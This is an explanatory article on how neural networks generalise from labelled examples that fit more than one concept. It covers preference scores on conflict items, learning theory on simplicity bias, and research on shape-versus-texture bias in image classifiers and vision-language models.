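# Which concept a neural network learns from ambiguous labelled examples

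## When labelled examples fit more than one concept

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from labelled items, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them or reviews marked positive or negative, and then has to label new ones. A child who hears a new word faces much the same task, because she has to work out what else the word applies to. In both cases the examples are finite, and more than one rule nearly always fits them all. Which rule the learner adopts therefore depends partly on something outside the examples.

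Suppose a teacher holds up three red cubes and calls each of them a "dax". If "dax" means cube, then a blue cube is a dax and a red ball isn't, and if it means red thing, the reverse is true. A *candidate concept* is a rule for assigning labels that agrees with every training example, so "cube" and "red thing" are both candidate concepts. The three cubes are *ambiguous examples*, meaning labelled examples that at least two candidate concepts fit equally well. The blue cube and the red ball are *conflict items*, meaning test items whose labels differ between the two candidates. A fourth red cube is a dax under both candidates and a blue ball is a dax under neither, so neither item would help test which concept was learned.

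A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the examples equally well. The term is neutral. A learner with no inductive bias would have no grounds for answering either question about the dax. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) state in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that data never fully determine how a learner should treat cases it has not seen, a point they credit to work by Mitchell from 1980.

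### How a network takes in examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network labels an example, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This happens thousands or millions of times. Suppose one setting of the weights makes the network identify cubes and another makes it identify red things. Both settings have zero error on red cubes, so training on those examples doesn't move the weights from one setting to the other. Which setting training reaches depends on the network's structure, its initial weights and the order of the examples.

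Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, changing its weights in the same way as the original training. Large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can also learn a task from examples the user puts in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave a model sixteen short texts, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and then another text with the label left blank, which the model filled in by continuing the prompt. A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text or by marking the image, so an experimenter can show it pictures of red cubes.

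The best-known illustration of ambiguous examples in machine learning is a probably untrue story about tanks. In the version the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, the US Army wanted a network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on 100 more that they had held back, and it labelled them all correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and their photographs of empty forest from sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

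Testing the network on the 100 photographs kept back showed that it had not simply memorised its training set. But those photographs came from the same batch, so "tank" and "cloudy" agreed on every one of them. The researchers had no conflict items, such as a tank in sunshine or an empty wood under cloud, that could have separated the two concepts.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected several decades of retellings of the tank story and found no primary source for any of them. The retellings differ on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network learned to detect the weather, the time of day, or an accident in developing the film. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk looked for the original study and found a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that already called the story a "legend". Gwern's best guess is that the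 story began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier where, after a talk on tank detection, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. He may well have been wrong, because the research Gwern thinks Fredkin heard about, by Kanal and Randall, used image processing that removes overall brightness.

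Documented cases are less dramatic. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier trained to find cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another collection. He also cites a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which a non-neural system recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the pictures.

### Counting the answers

The way round the weakness of those 100 photographs is to build the test set out of conflict items and nothing else. An experimenter trains the learner where two candidate concepts agree, tests it where they disagree, and counts. Si and colleagues write this out formally. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two candidate concepts, each a function from items to labels. Every training example $(x, y)$ satisfies $h_1(x) = h_2(x) = y$, and every item $x$ in the test set $T$ satisfies $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$. If $f$ is the rule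 that the learner ends up applying, its *preference score* for $h_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h_1(x)]$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if the learner's label matches that of $h_1$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score is simply the share of conflict items that the learner labels as $h_1$ would. In one of their set-ups the training examples are positive reviews of films, labelled 1, and negative reviews of restaurants, labelled 0. The label could track sentiment or topic, and a positive review of a restaurant separates the two.

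If a learner labels 73 of 100 conflict items for "dax" by shape, its preference score for shape is 0.73. Only two labels are available, so the other 27 answers must follow colour. The score for colour is therefore 0.27, and the two scores always add up to 1. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the shape score, which turns 0.73 into a bias of 0.23 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. A learner that tossed a coin for each item would label 50 by shape on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 73 is very unlikely to be luck, whereas 55 could easily be.

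A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because different learners can produce it. The learner may give shape and colour equal weight, or it may never have learned the word and be guessing. New red cubes and blue balls, on which both candidate concepts agree, will tell these two apart, since only the guesser gets them wrong. A learner that answers "dax" to everything also scores 0.5 if half the conflict items are blue cubes and half are red balls. With 80 blue cubes and 20 red balls, it would score 0.8 for shape while ignoring shape, which is a good reason to balance the test set as Si and colleagues do. A learner could also have a definite concept that isn't one of the two the experimenter had in mind. If it took "dax" to mean "red cube", it would reject every conflict item and score 0.5 on a balanced set.

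The score can also be 0.5 because two opposite preferences cancel. A learner might go by shape for toys and by colour for fruit. Or the experimenter might train the same network ten times and average over five runs that went by shape and five that went by colour. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) shows that separate runs can diverge. It reports on image networks fine-tuned to judge whether two shapes are the same, with five runs for each set-up. In two of the set-ups, most runs reached high accuracy on three unfamiliar sets of images, but one run of one network and two of another did much worse on all three. The runs started from identical weights and differed only in how the training data was divided into batches. The study measured accuracy rather than preference, but there too a mean of the five runs could describe none of them.

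Averaging results over training runs is still useful. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. It measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement and are distinct from inductive biases. Some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but the average over seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model. It is therefore sensible to report both the average and the separate runs.

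Whether an extra example resolves the ambiguity depends on the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", with a green circle as the test. The green circle is a dax if colour determines the label and a fep if shape does. If a purple diamond is added, also labelled "fep", shape alone can no longer explain the labels, because one diamond is a dax and the other a fep. A learner that looks for the smallest sufficient rule will therefore use colour and call the green circle a dax. For a learner that goes by overall resemblance, the test is still ambiguous, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax, its shape with the first fep, and nothing with the new one. An inductive bias therefore covers how a learner combines features as well as which features it favours. The standard neural networks in their experiments tended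 to rely on resemblance.

### Gavagai and grue

Even with the purple diamond included, "green diamond" remains a candidate concept for "dax". A preference score compares only the candidates someone has named, and two twentieth-century philosophers argued that there are always other candidates.

W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine observes that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker, like us, has a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Pointing won't help, because wherever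 there is a rabbit there are also its parts and its present stage, so the example has no conflict items in the sense used above. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that what a speaker refers to can never be settled. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the dax example is ambiguous, since some cubes aren't red and some red things aren't cubes.

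Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* poses a problem about prediction. Given a future time $t$, a thing is "grue" if it is examined before $t and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the second predicts that the first emerald examined after $t$ will be blue. Conflict items, on which the two concepts disagree, do exist here, but no one can examine them until $t$ has passed.

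Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words are taken as basic, so the date in "grue" does not make it more contrived than "green". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, Goodman showed this by defining "bleen" the other way round (blue if examined before $t$, otherwise green). Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green" (grue if examined before $t$, otherwise bleen). The form of the two languages therefore gives no reason to prefer ours. Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose, and it makes the choice depend on their history.

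Children get past the problem somehow. The psychologist Ellen Markman (1991), in *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, argued that not even a sophisticated adult could learn a word by considering every possible meaning and waiting for evidence to eliminate all but one. Children must start with a restricted set of guesses. The three restrictions that Markman proposed are:

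1. The whole-object assumption: a new word names an entire object, not a part, substance or property of it.
2. The taxonomic assumption: a word groups things of the same kind, not things that merely occur together.
3. Mutual exclusivity: an object has only one label, so a new word names something not yet named.

Markman acknowledged conflicting evidence on whether children have these assumptions when they first begin to speak.

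### Built in, or learned earlier

Some inductive biases are part of the learner's design. AISafety.info gives the example of a person who records her energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict her energy at other times. The method works tolerably well between the points, but beyond them it predicts that her energy will keep falling forever, when it actually goes up and down. More data would not fix this, because a method that extends straight lines cannot follow a cycle. More sophisticated algorithms also have built-in biases. *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* notes that decision-tree methods, which classify by a branching series of questions, favour simple trees, while naive Bayes, a statistical method, favours functions that treat the features as independent of one another. It adds that no such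 bias is best across all possible problems.

Other biases come from earlier training. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), a network with random starting weights had to choose which of several new objects matched a given one. It chose the object with the same shape 35% of the time, the same colour 33% and the same texture 32%, as one would expect from a design that favours none of them. After training on a small set of categories, the network was far more sensitive to changes in shape than in colour. Its design had not changed, so the preference must have come from the training.

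Most networks now in use have biases of both sorts, and it can be hard to tell which of them produced a given score. Gwern points out that in the tank example, a modern image classifier would often be a convolutional network, whose design favours edges and local patterns over overall brightness. Its makers usually start with a network trained on about a million varied photographs and fine-tune it on their few hundred pictures, so it also has a strong preference for edges from its earlier training. He thinks such a network could not easily learn to classify the pictures by brightness alone.

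An experimenter can separate the two sources by keeping the design fixed and varying only the earlier training. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does this for grammar, using language models trained on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese. The candidate concepts are rules that depend on how phrases nest inside one another and rules that depend only on word order. Each language has two training sets of equal length. One leaves out the sentences that support the nesting rule, so the rest fits both rules. The other replaces some of the ambiguous sentences with ones that support the nesting rule. The models differ only in their training text, so any difference in how they generalise must come from those sentences.

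## Inductive bias in learning theory and the preference for simple functions

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued by counting alone that a learner with no inductive bias can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

Suppose every object is a cube or a ball, red or blue, and large or small, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A concept assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible concepts. A teacher says that red cubes of both sizes are daxes and that blue balls of both sizes are not. The other four kinds, the large and small blue cubes and red balls, have no labels. Any combination of labels on those four agrees with what the teacher has said, so $2^4 = 16$ candidate concepts remain.

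Eight of the 16 candidates classify a large blue cube as a dax and eight don't, because each way of labelling the other three unlabelled kinds appears in two candidates, one of each type. The other unlabelled kinds split the candidates evenly too, so a learner that gave all 16 an equal vote would get a tie every time. More examples wouldn't help, because even after seven labels two candidates remain, and only one of them classifies the eighth kind as a dax.

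Almost any preference among the candidates would break some of the ties. Suppose the learner considers only concepts that depend on a single feature. The labelled examples rule out size, since they include both large daxes and large things that aren't daxes. That leaves two of the 16 candidates, "cube" and "red". These two disagree on all four unlabelled kinds, so the learner needs a further preference before it can label any of them.

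### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from 1996, extends this argument to every learning algorithm. When all possible target concepts are weighted equally, every algorithm has the same average error on items outside the training set. With two labels that error is 50%, because whatever label the algorithm gives the large blue cube, half of the targets that fit the teacher's examples make that label wrong. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to a strongly biased network, a weakly biased one and a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit, all of which do equally badly when averaged over all targets.

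The crucial assumption is the equal weighting. It amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided the label of each unseen item, in which case the earlier labels carry no information about it and nobody could learn anything. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, reply that real problems are nothing like this. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. Very few strings can be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. With seven binary features, for example, there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ concepts, but fewer than $2^{100}$ programs are shorter than 100 bits, so they can produce fewer than one concept in 268 million. An equal weighting therefore puts almost all its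 weight on patternless concepts, which Goldblum and colleagues say are extremely uncommon in practice. They add that a preference for low-complexity labellings is enough for learning when the data themselves have low complexity.

I think the reply succeeds against the use of the theorem as a counsel of despair.

The preference for simple functions explains how learning is possible in a world with regularities. But "cube" and "red" are both regularities, and a simple labelling of the objects could follow either.

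### A guarantee for simple concepts, and its limit

Learning theory offers a more exact reason to favour simple concepts. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each concept $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Suppose the $m$ training examples are independent draws from one source. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept $h$ that fits all of them satisfies

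$$\text{error}(h) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}$$

where the error is the share of further items from the same source that $h$ labels wrongly. This is the Occam bound, after the medieval maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

The proof starts from the probability that a concept $h$ with error $\varepsilon$ fits all $m$ examples, which is $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above the limit on the right-hand side, this probability is below $\delta P(h)$. Adding these probabilities over all such concepts shows that the chance of any of them fitting the examples is at most $\delta$.

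For a concept with weight $2^{-10}$, a training set of 1000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the two logarithms are 6.93 and 3.00, so the error is at most 9.93/1000, or about 1%. With a weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit rises to about 7%. Mingard and colleagues use the version that gives every concept in a set the same weight. If that set contains all $2^{128}$ concepts on seven binary features and there are 64 examples, the limit is 1.43, which is useless because no error can exceed 1.

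The guarantees favour simple concepts only if the designer gives those concepts larger weights. For example, a designer can write concepts in a code and give a 10-bit concept the weight $2^{-10}$, so that concepts with shorter codes get better guarantees. The proof would also hold if "grue" had a weight of one half and "green" a weight of one millionth.

The bound also doesn't limit errors on conflict items. If the source produces only red cubes and blue balls, "cube" and "red" agree on everything it produces. Both fit the 1000 examples, can have weight $2^{-10}$, and have zero error, which is below the 1% limit. Blue cubes never come from this source, so their labels don't count towards the error. The tank detector in the story could have satisfied the bound on its photographs while classifying the weather instead of tanks.

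Having very few conflict items is nearly as much of a problem as having none. If one item in a thousand is a conflict item, a training set of 1000 contains none about 37% of the time. A concept that labelled every conflict item wrongly would have an error rate of only 0.1%.

### Networks with random weights

An experimenter can measure something in a neural network that plays the same role as the weights $P(h)$, although nobody writes those weights into the network. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. They set its parameters at random, without any training, and recorded its output for all 128 possible input combinations. The resulting 128-bit string identifies the function that the network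 computes. They repeated this with new random parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

Some functions appeared again and again, which would almost never happen if all $2^{128}$ were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. If this rule holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though no one could check this directly by sampling.

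The common functions were simple ones. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the experimenters used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns turn up as one reads a string from left to right. A string that alternates 0 and 1 throughout scores low and a string of coin tosses scores high. Every high-probability function had low complexity. This fits an earlier theoretical result about maps from inputs to outputs in general,

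$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's probability by the same factor. Since this is only a ceiling, a particular simple function can still be rare.

These probabilities matter for ambiguous examples because of what happens when a training set $S$ comes in. Keep the random draws that fit every example in $S$ and throw away the rest. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ both fit, none of their draws go, and so

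$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid S)}{P(h_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The examples eliminate other concepts but leave the odds between these two exactly where they were. (A learner that assumed the examples were drawn from the concept's own members would shift the odds towards the narrower concept, which psychologists call the size principle.)

Real training adjusts weights step by step rather than drawing them at random until something fits. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two on their small network. The probability that training ended at a given function was close, with some scatter, to an approximation of its probability under random drawing. They called this promising but said the question needed much more work. They had to use variants of the standard training method, which did not reach zero error on the task. Mingard and colleagues cite a larger study from 2021 that found rough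 agreement across many datasets and network designs.

Networks might generalise well for some reason other than their preference for simple functions. Testing this requires varying the preference. Mingard and colleagues did this in a ten-layer network whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Raising the standard deviation of the distribution of starting weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. The same change made hardly any difference in networks whose units use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

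They trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks classified all 64 correctly, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, the network with narrow starting weights made far fewer errors than the one with wide starting weights. The narrow-weight network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the wide-weight network usually learned a more complex one. On very complex targets, both did badly. So a preference for simple functions helps when the target is simple, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

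The size of the gap is surprising because even the network with wide starting weights was strongly biased towards simple functions. The researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more likely in it than the average function. The gap is large because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, which is nearly what happened with narrow starting weights. If the probability falls a little more slowly, as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total for each level grows as $2^{0.2K}$, and functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times more likely than functions of complexity 20.

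Wider starting weights also worsened performance on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). This result is encouraging, but the experimenters could not calculate all the relevant probabilities for networks of that size. They also claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. Training methods may add other biases, and the experimenters think these probably account for much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4.

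### An easy feature against a hard one

To study how simplicity affects which of two predictive features a network learns, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure each feature's simplicity exactly. They counted the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary between the two labels needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because positive numbers have one label and negative numbers the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the labels alternate over five stretches of the number line, so the boundary needs four pieces. A 7-slab feature needs six.

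One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, and each was enough to predict every label. After training, the experimenters gave each test item the slab values of another item drawn at random. About half the items became conflict items, in which the slabs and the linear feature indicated different labels. The networks' answers did not change at all, so their preference score for the linear feature was 1. When the experimenters swapped the linear feature instead, performance fell to chance. The result held for three types of network, and for a network trained on a dataset with 249 slab features and one linear feature.

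When the linear feature was removed, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples. The simple feature does not have to be linear, since networks given one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features used only the 5-slab one. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a network with a single hidden layer and a simplified version of the data, that training makes the weights on the linear feature large and leaves those on the slab feature close to their random starting values.

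They repeated the test with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit alone. Swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In all of these datasets the examples are fully ambiguous, and simplicity acts as a tiebreaker. Networks can also prefer a simple feature to a more complex one that predicts the labels better. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, and paired it with 7-slab features that predicted all of them. Networks of six sizes still relied on the linear feature and got about 95% of test items right. They fitted between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples, presumably by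 memorising many of the noisy ones.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar but less extreme trade-off. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. A single layer of a network could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits. The hard feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true and so can't be worked out from either alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the experimenters varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the networks used the hard one. They shifted towards the easy feature as it became more reliable, and already preferred it at 80%, when it was still less reliable than the hard one.

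Both results come from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that theirs holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work had no general definition of a feature. This is a reason to use artificial data, because the features are much easier to identify in a picture made by stacking a digit on a truck than in an ordinary photograph. Their paper gives a rigorous definition, but for networks with one hidden layer.

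Shah and colleagues tried to weaken this strong preference for simplicity by combining several independently trained networks, and by training on examples altered to cause mistakes. Neither method made the networks use the complex features. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* suggests preferring less simple solutions when a problem is difficult. If engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a trivial solution probably relies on some accident of the training set. One of the paper's two methods uses a deliberately limited network to detect such shortcuts. This approach depends on knowing in advance that the problem is hard, and it would be a poor choice for learning the word "dax", where a one-feature rule may well be correct.

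### What "simple" is relative to

So far, "simple" has meant a short program, a string with few new patterns, or a boundary with few pieces. These definitions can conflict, and each depends on a choice made beforehand.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for a long string of data, but it can change which of two short concepts, such as "green" and "grue", is simpler. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "grue" is simpler than "green".

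Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the experimenter lists the inputs. In the usual order, the function "the last feature is on" produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a very simple string. Shuffling the same 128 inputs makes the same function produce a string that looks random. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked their result with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for each function. All of the measures correlated with one another and with probability, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure. But the measures differed in which regularities they captured, and the researchers left open which one best captures the regularities of real data.

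The number of pieces in a boundary depends on how the inputs are encoded. Hermann and Lampinen's exclusive-or feature is hard for a network that receives the bits separately. If the experimenter added an input equal to the exclusive-or of those bits, the feature would become linear, although the concept would be the same.

Hermann and Lampinen measured how easily each feature could be recovered from an untrained network. They passed images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours through two kinds of convolutional network with random weights, then fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. Next they trained networks on images in which two of the features predicted the label equally well. Colour again came out ahead of shape, and shape ahead of texture. In one of the networks, training on images where colour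 and shape both predicted the label made shape harder to recover than it had been before training.

Saying that networks prefer simple features is circular if a feature counts as simple only because networks prefer it. Measuring the untrained network avoids this, and Hermann and Lampinen recommend it as a way to predict, with little computation, which features a network might use. But the measurement doesn't establish preference, because a linear classifier can recover information that has no effect on the network's answers, and the image experiments did not include a test on conflict items.

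A measure tied to the network can also detect differences that a person looking at the data would miss. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can do harm even when groups are equally represented and the data contain no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

The counting argument left two concepts, "cube" and "red". Each depends on one feature and takes one short English word, so by those standards they are equally simple, and a preference for simplicity does not favour either. But in the convolutional networks that Hermann and Lampinen tested, colour was easier to extract than shape before training began.

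## Shape or texture: image classifiers

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both predict the label, so a network trained on such photographs could learn to recognise cats by either one. Researchers usually train image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Until about 2018, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet learned shapes, combining edges into parts such as wheels and parts into whole cars.

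In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) doubted that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by shape. One reason was that a network can do well on ImageNet with little information about shape. A network restricted to patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, has the right category among its top five guesses for 86% of test photographs, compared with 93% for a standard network. With patches 9 pixels wide, which can show fur but not an animal's outline, it reaches 70%.

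The researchers first removed texture from the images. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but they had trained on photographs, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore needed conflict items that still looked somewhat like photographs.

### The cue-conflict test

The researchers made these images with style transfer, an algorithm that gradually adjusts a picture until a trained network's internal responses to it match two targets. The first is the layout of features in one picture, such as a cat. The second is the overall statistics of features, regardless of position, in another picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin. The result is a cat with the skin of an elephant. For objects with no distinctive surface, such as bottles, the researchers used a photograph of many of them side by side as the texture.

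With 16 categories there are 256 pairings of shape and texture, and five images of each made 1,280. In 80 of these the shape and the texture came from the same category, which leaves 1,200 conflict items. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, which I will call the shape score and which the papers call shape bias, is

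$$\text{shape score} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape's category and the texture's category. This differs from the preference score defined earlier, because it leaves out every image that the learner put in one of the other 14 categories.

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The four network designs date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, although researchers in this area still usually test ResNet-50.

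Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused the preference for texture by repainting all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape score of 81%. The network restricted to 9-pixel patches got only 10% of repainted test images right within five guesses, which suggests that the repainting removed most of the useful local information. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data and not from the design. They compared this preference to Occam's razor, since training does little to make a network learn anything else when texture is enough to classify the photographs.

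### What produces the preference

A network might also prefer texture because shape is hard for it to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) by training networks on the conflict images, labelled by either shape or texture. They also used large letters made of small copies of another letter, where identifying the large letter and identifying the small ones are equally solvable in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's results on artificial images, where shape came out ahead of texture.

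The way engineers crop training photographs affects how much a network relies on shape. A common method is to train on a random rectangle from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small rectangle from a picture of a cat often contains fur but no complete outline. Training on the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%, and also raised the scores of the other three networks tested.

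This complicates the idea that texture preference is an inductive bias. If the crops show texture more reliably than shape, then texture fits the training examples better. Part of the preference is then a response to evidence, and only the rest can be inductive bias.

Hermann and colleagues also distorted the colours of half the training images, blurred them and added noise. They added these changes one at a time, along with larger crops and longer training:

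| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions on 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

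The final network classified images by shape more often than by texture, even though it was not trained on any repainted images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about five points.

Changing the training objective had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated scored 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on category labels. A network trained to respond similarly to altered copies of the same photograph scored 37.0%. But a network trained on category labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably caused most of the increase over 21.9%.

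Architecture mattered little in the direct comparisons. A network that replaced convolution with attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the image according to their content, scored 20.2%, against 23.2% for the ordinary network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

Even the networks that classified images by texture contained information about shape. A simple classifier could recover the shape category of 77.9% of conflict images from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the texture category of 65.6%. Shape was harder to recover from the later layers, which turn the features into a category. However, AlexNet may not have used the information about shape that the classifier recovered.

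### Vision-language models

Vision-language models give more shape answers. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of 16 lettered options best described each image. The shape scores were between 53% and 74%. Asking for a short description instead gave similar scores on average. The models tested are an earlier generation, from 2023 and early 2024.

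Most of these models attach a language model to an image network trained to match pictures with captions. The best known such network is CLIP, and the version that many of the models used has a shape score of about 60% on its own. Gavrikov and colleagues argue that adding language changes whether a model relies more on shape or texture. They compared 11 models with the image network each one uses, and the results give this only modest support. Four of the differences were statistically significant, two towards shape and two towards texture, and the largest was 9.5 points.

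The wording of the question had a larger effect in at least one model. The researchers had a language model write prompts, using the resulting scores to revise them and push the shape score up or down. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape scores ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. The researchers optimised the prompts on the test images, so the range may be narrower on new ones. Prompts about texture generally moved the score further than prompts about shape, probably because the models already answered by shape when the question was neutral.

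Instructions affect people's scores too. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues asked ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. Their shape score fell from 96% to about 70%, so they still favoured shape. A score on this test therefore depends on the question asked as well as on the learner.

### Preference is not reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test cannot show what a network depends on. When two cues conflict, a network may classify by the one that is more prominent in that image, even if it depends mainly on the other cue in ordinary photographs.

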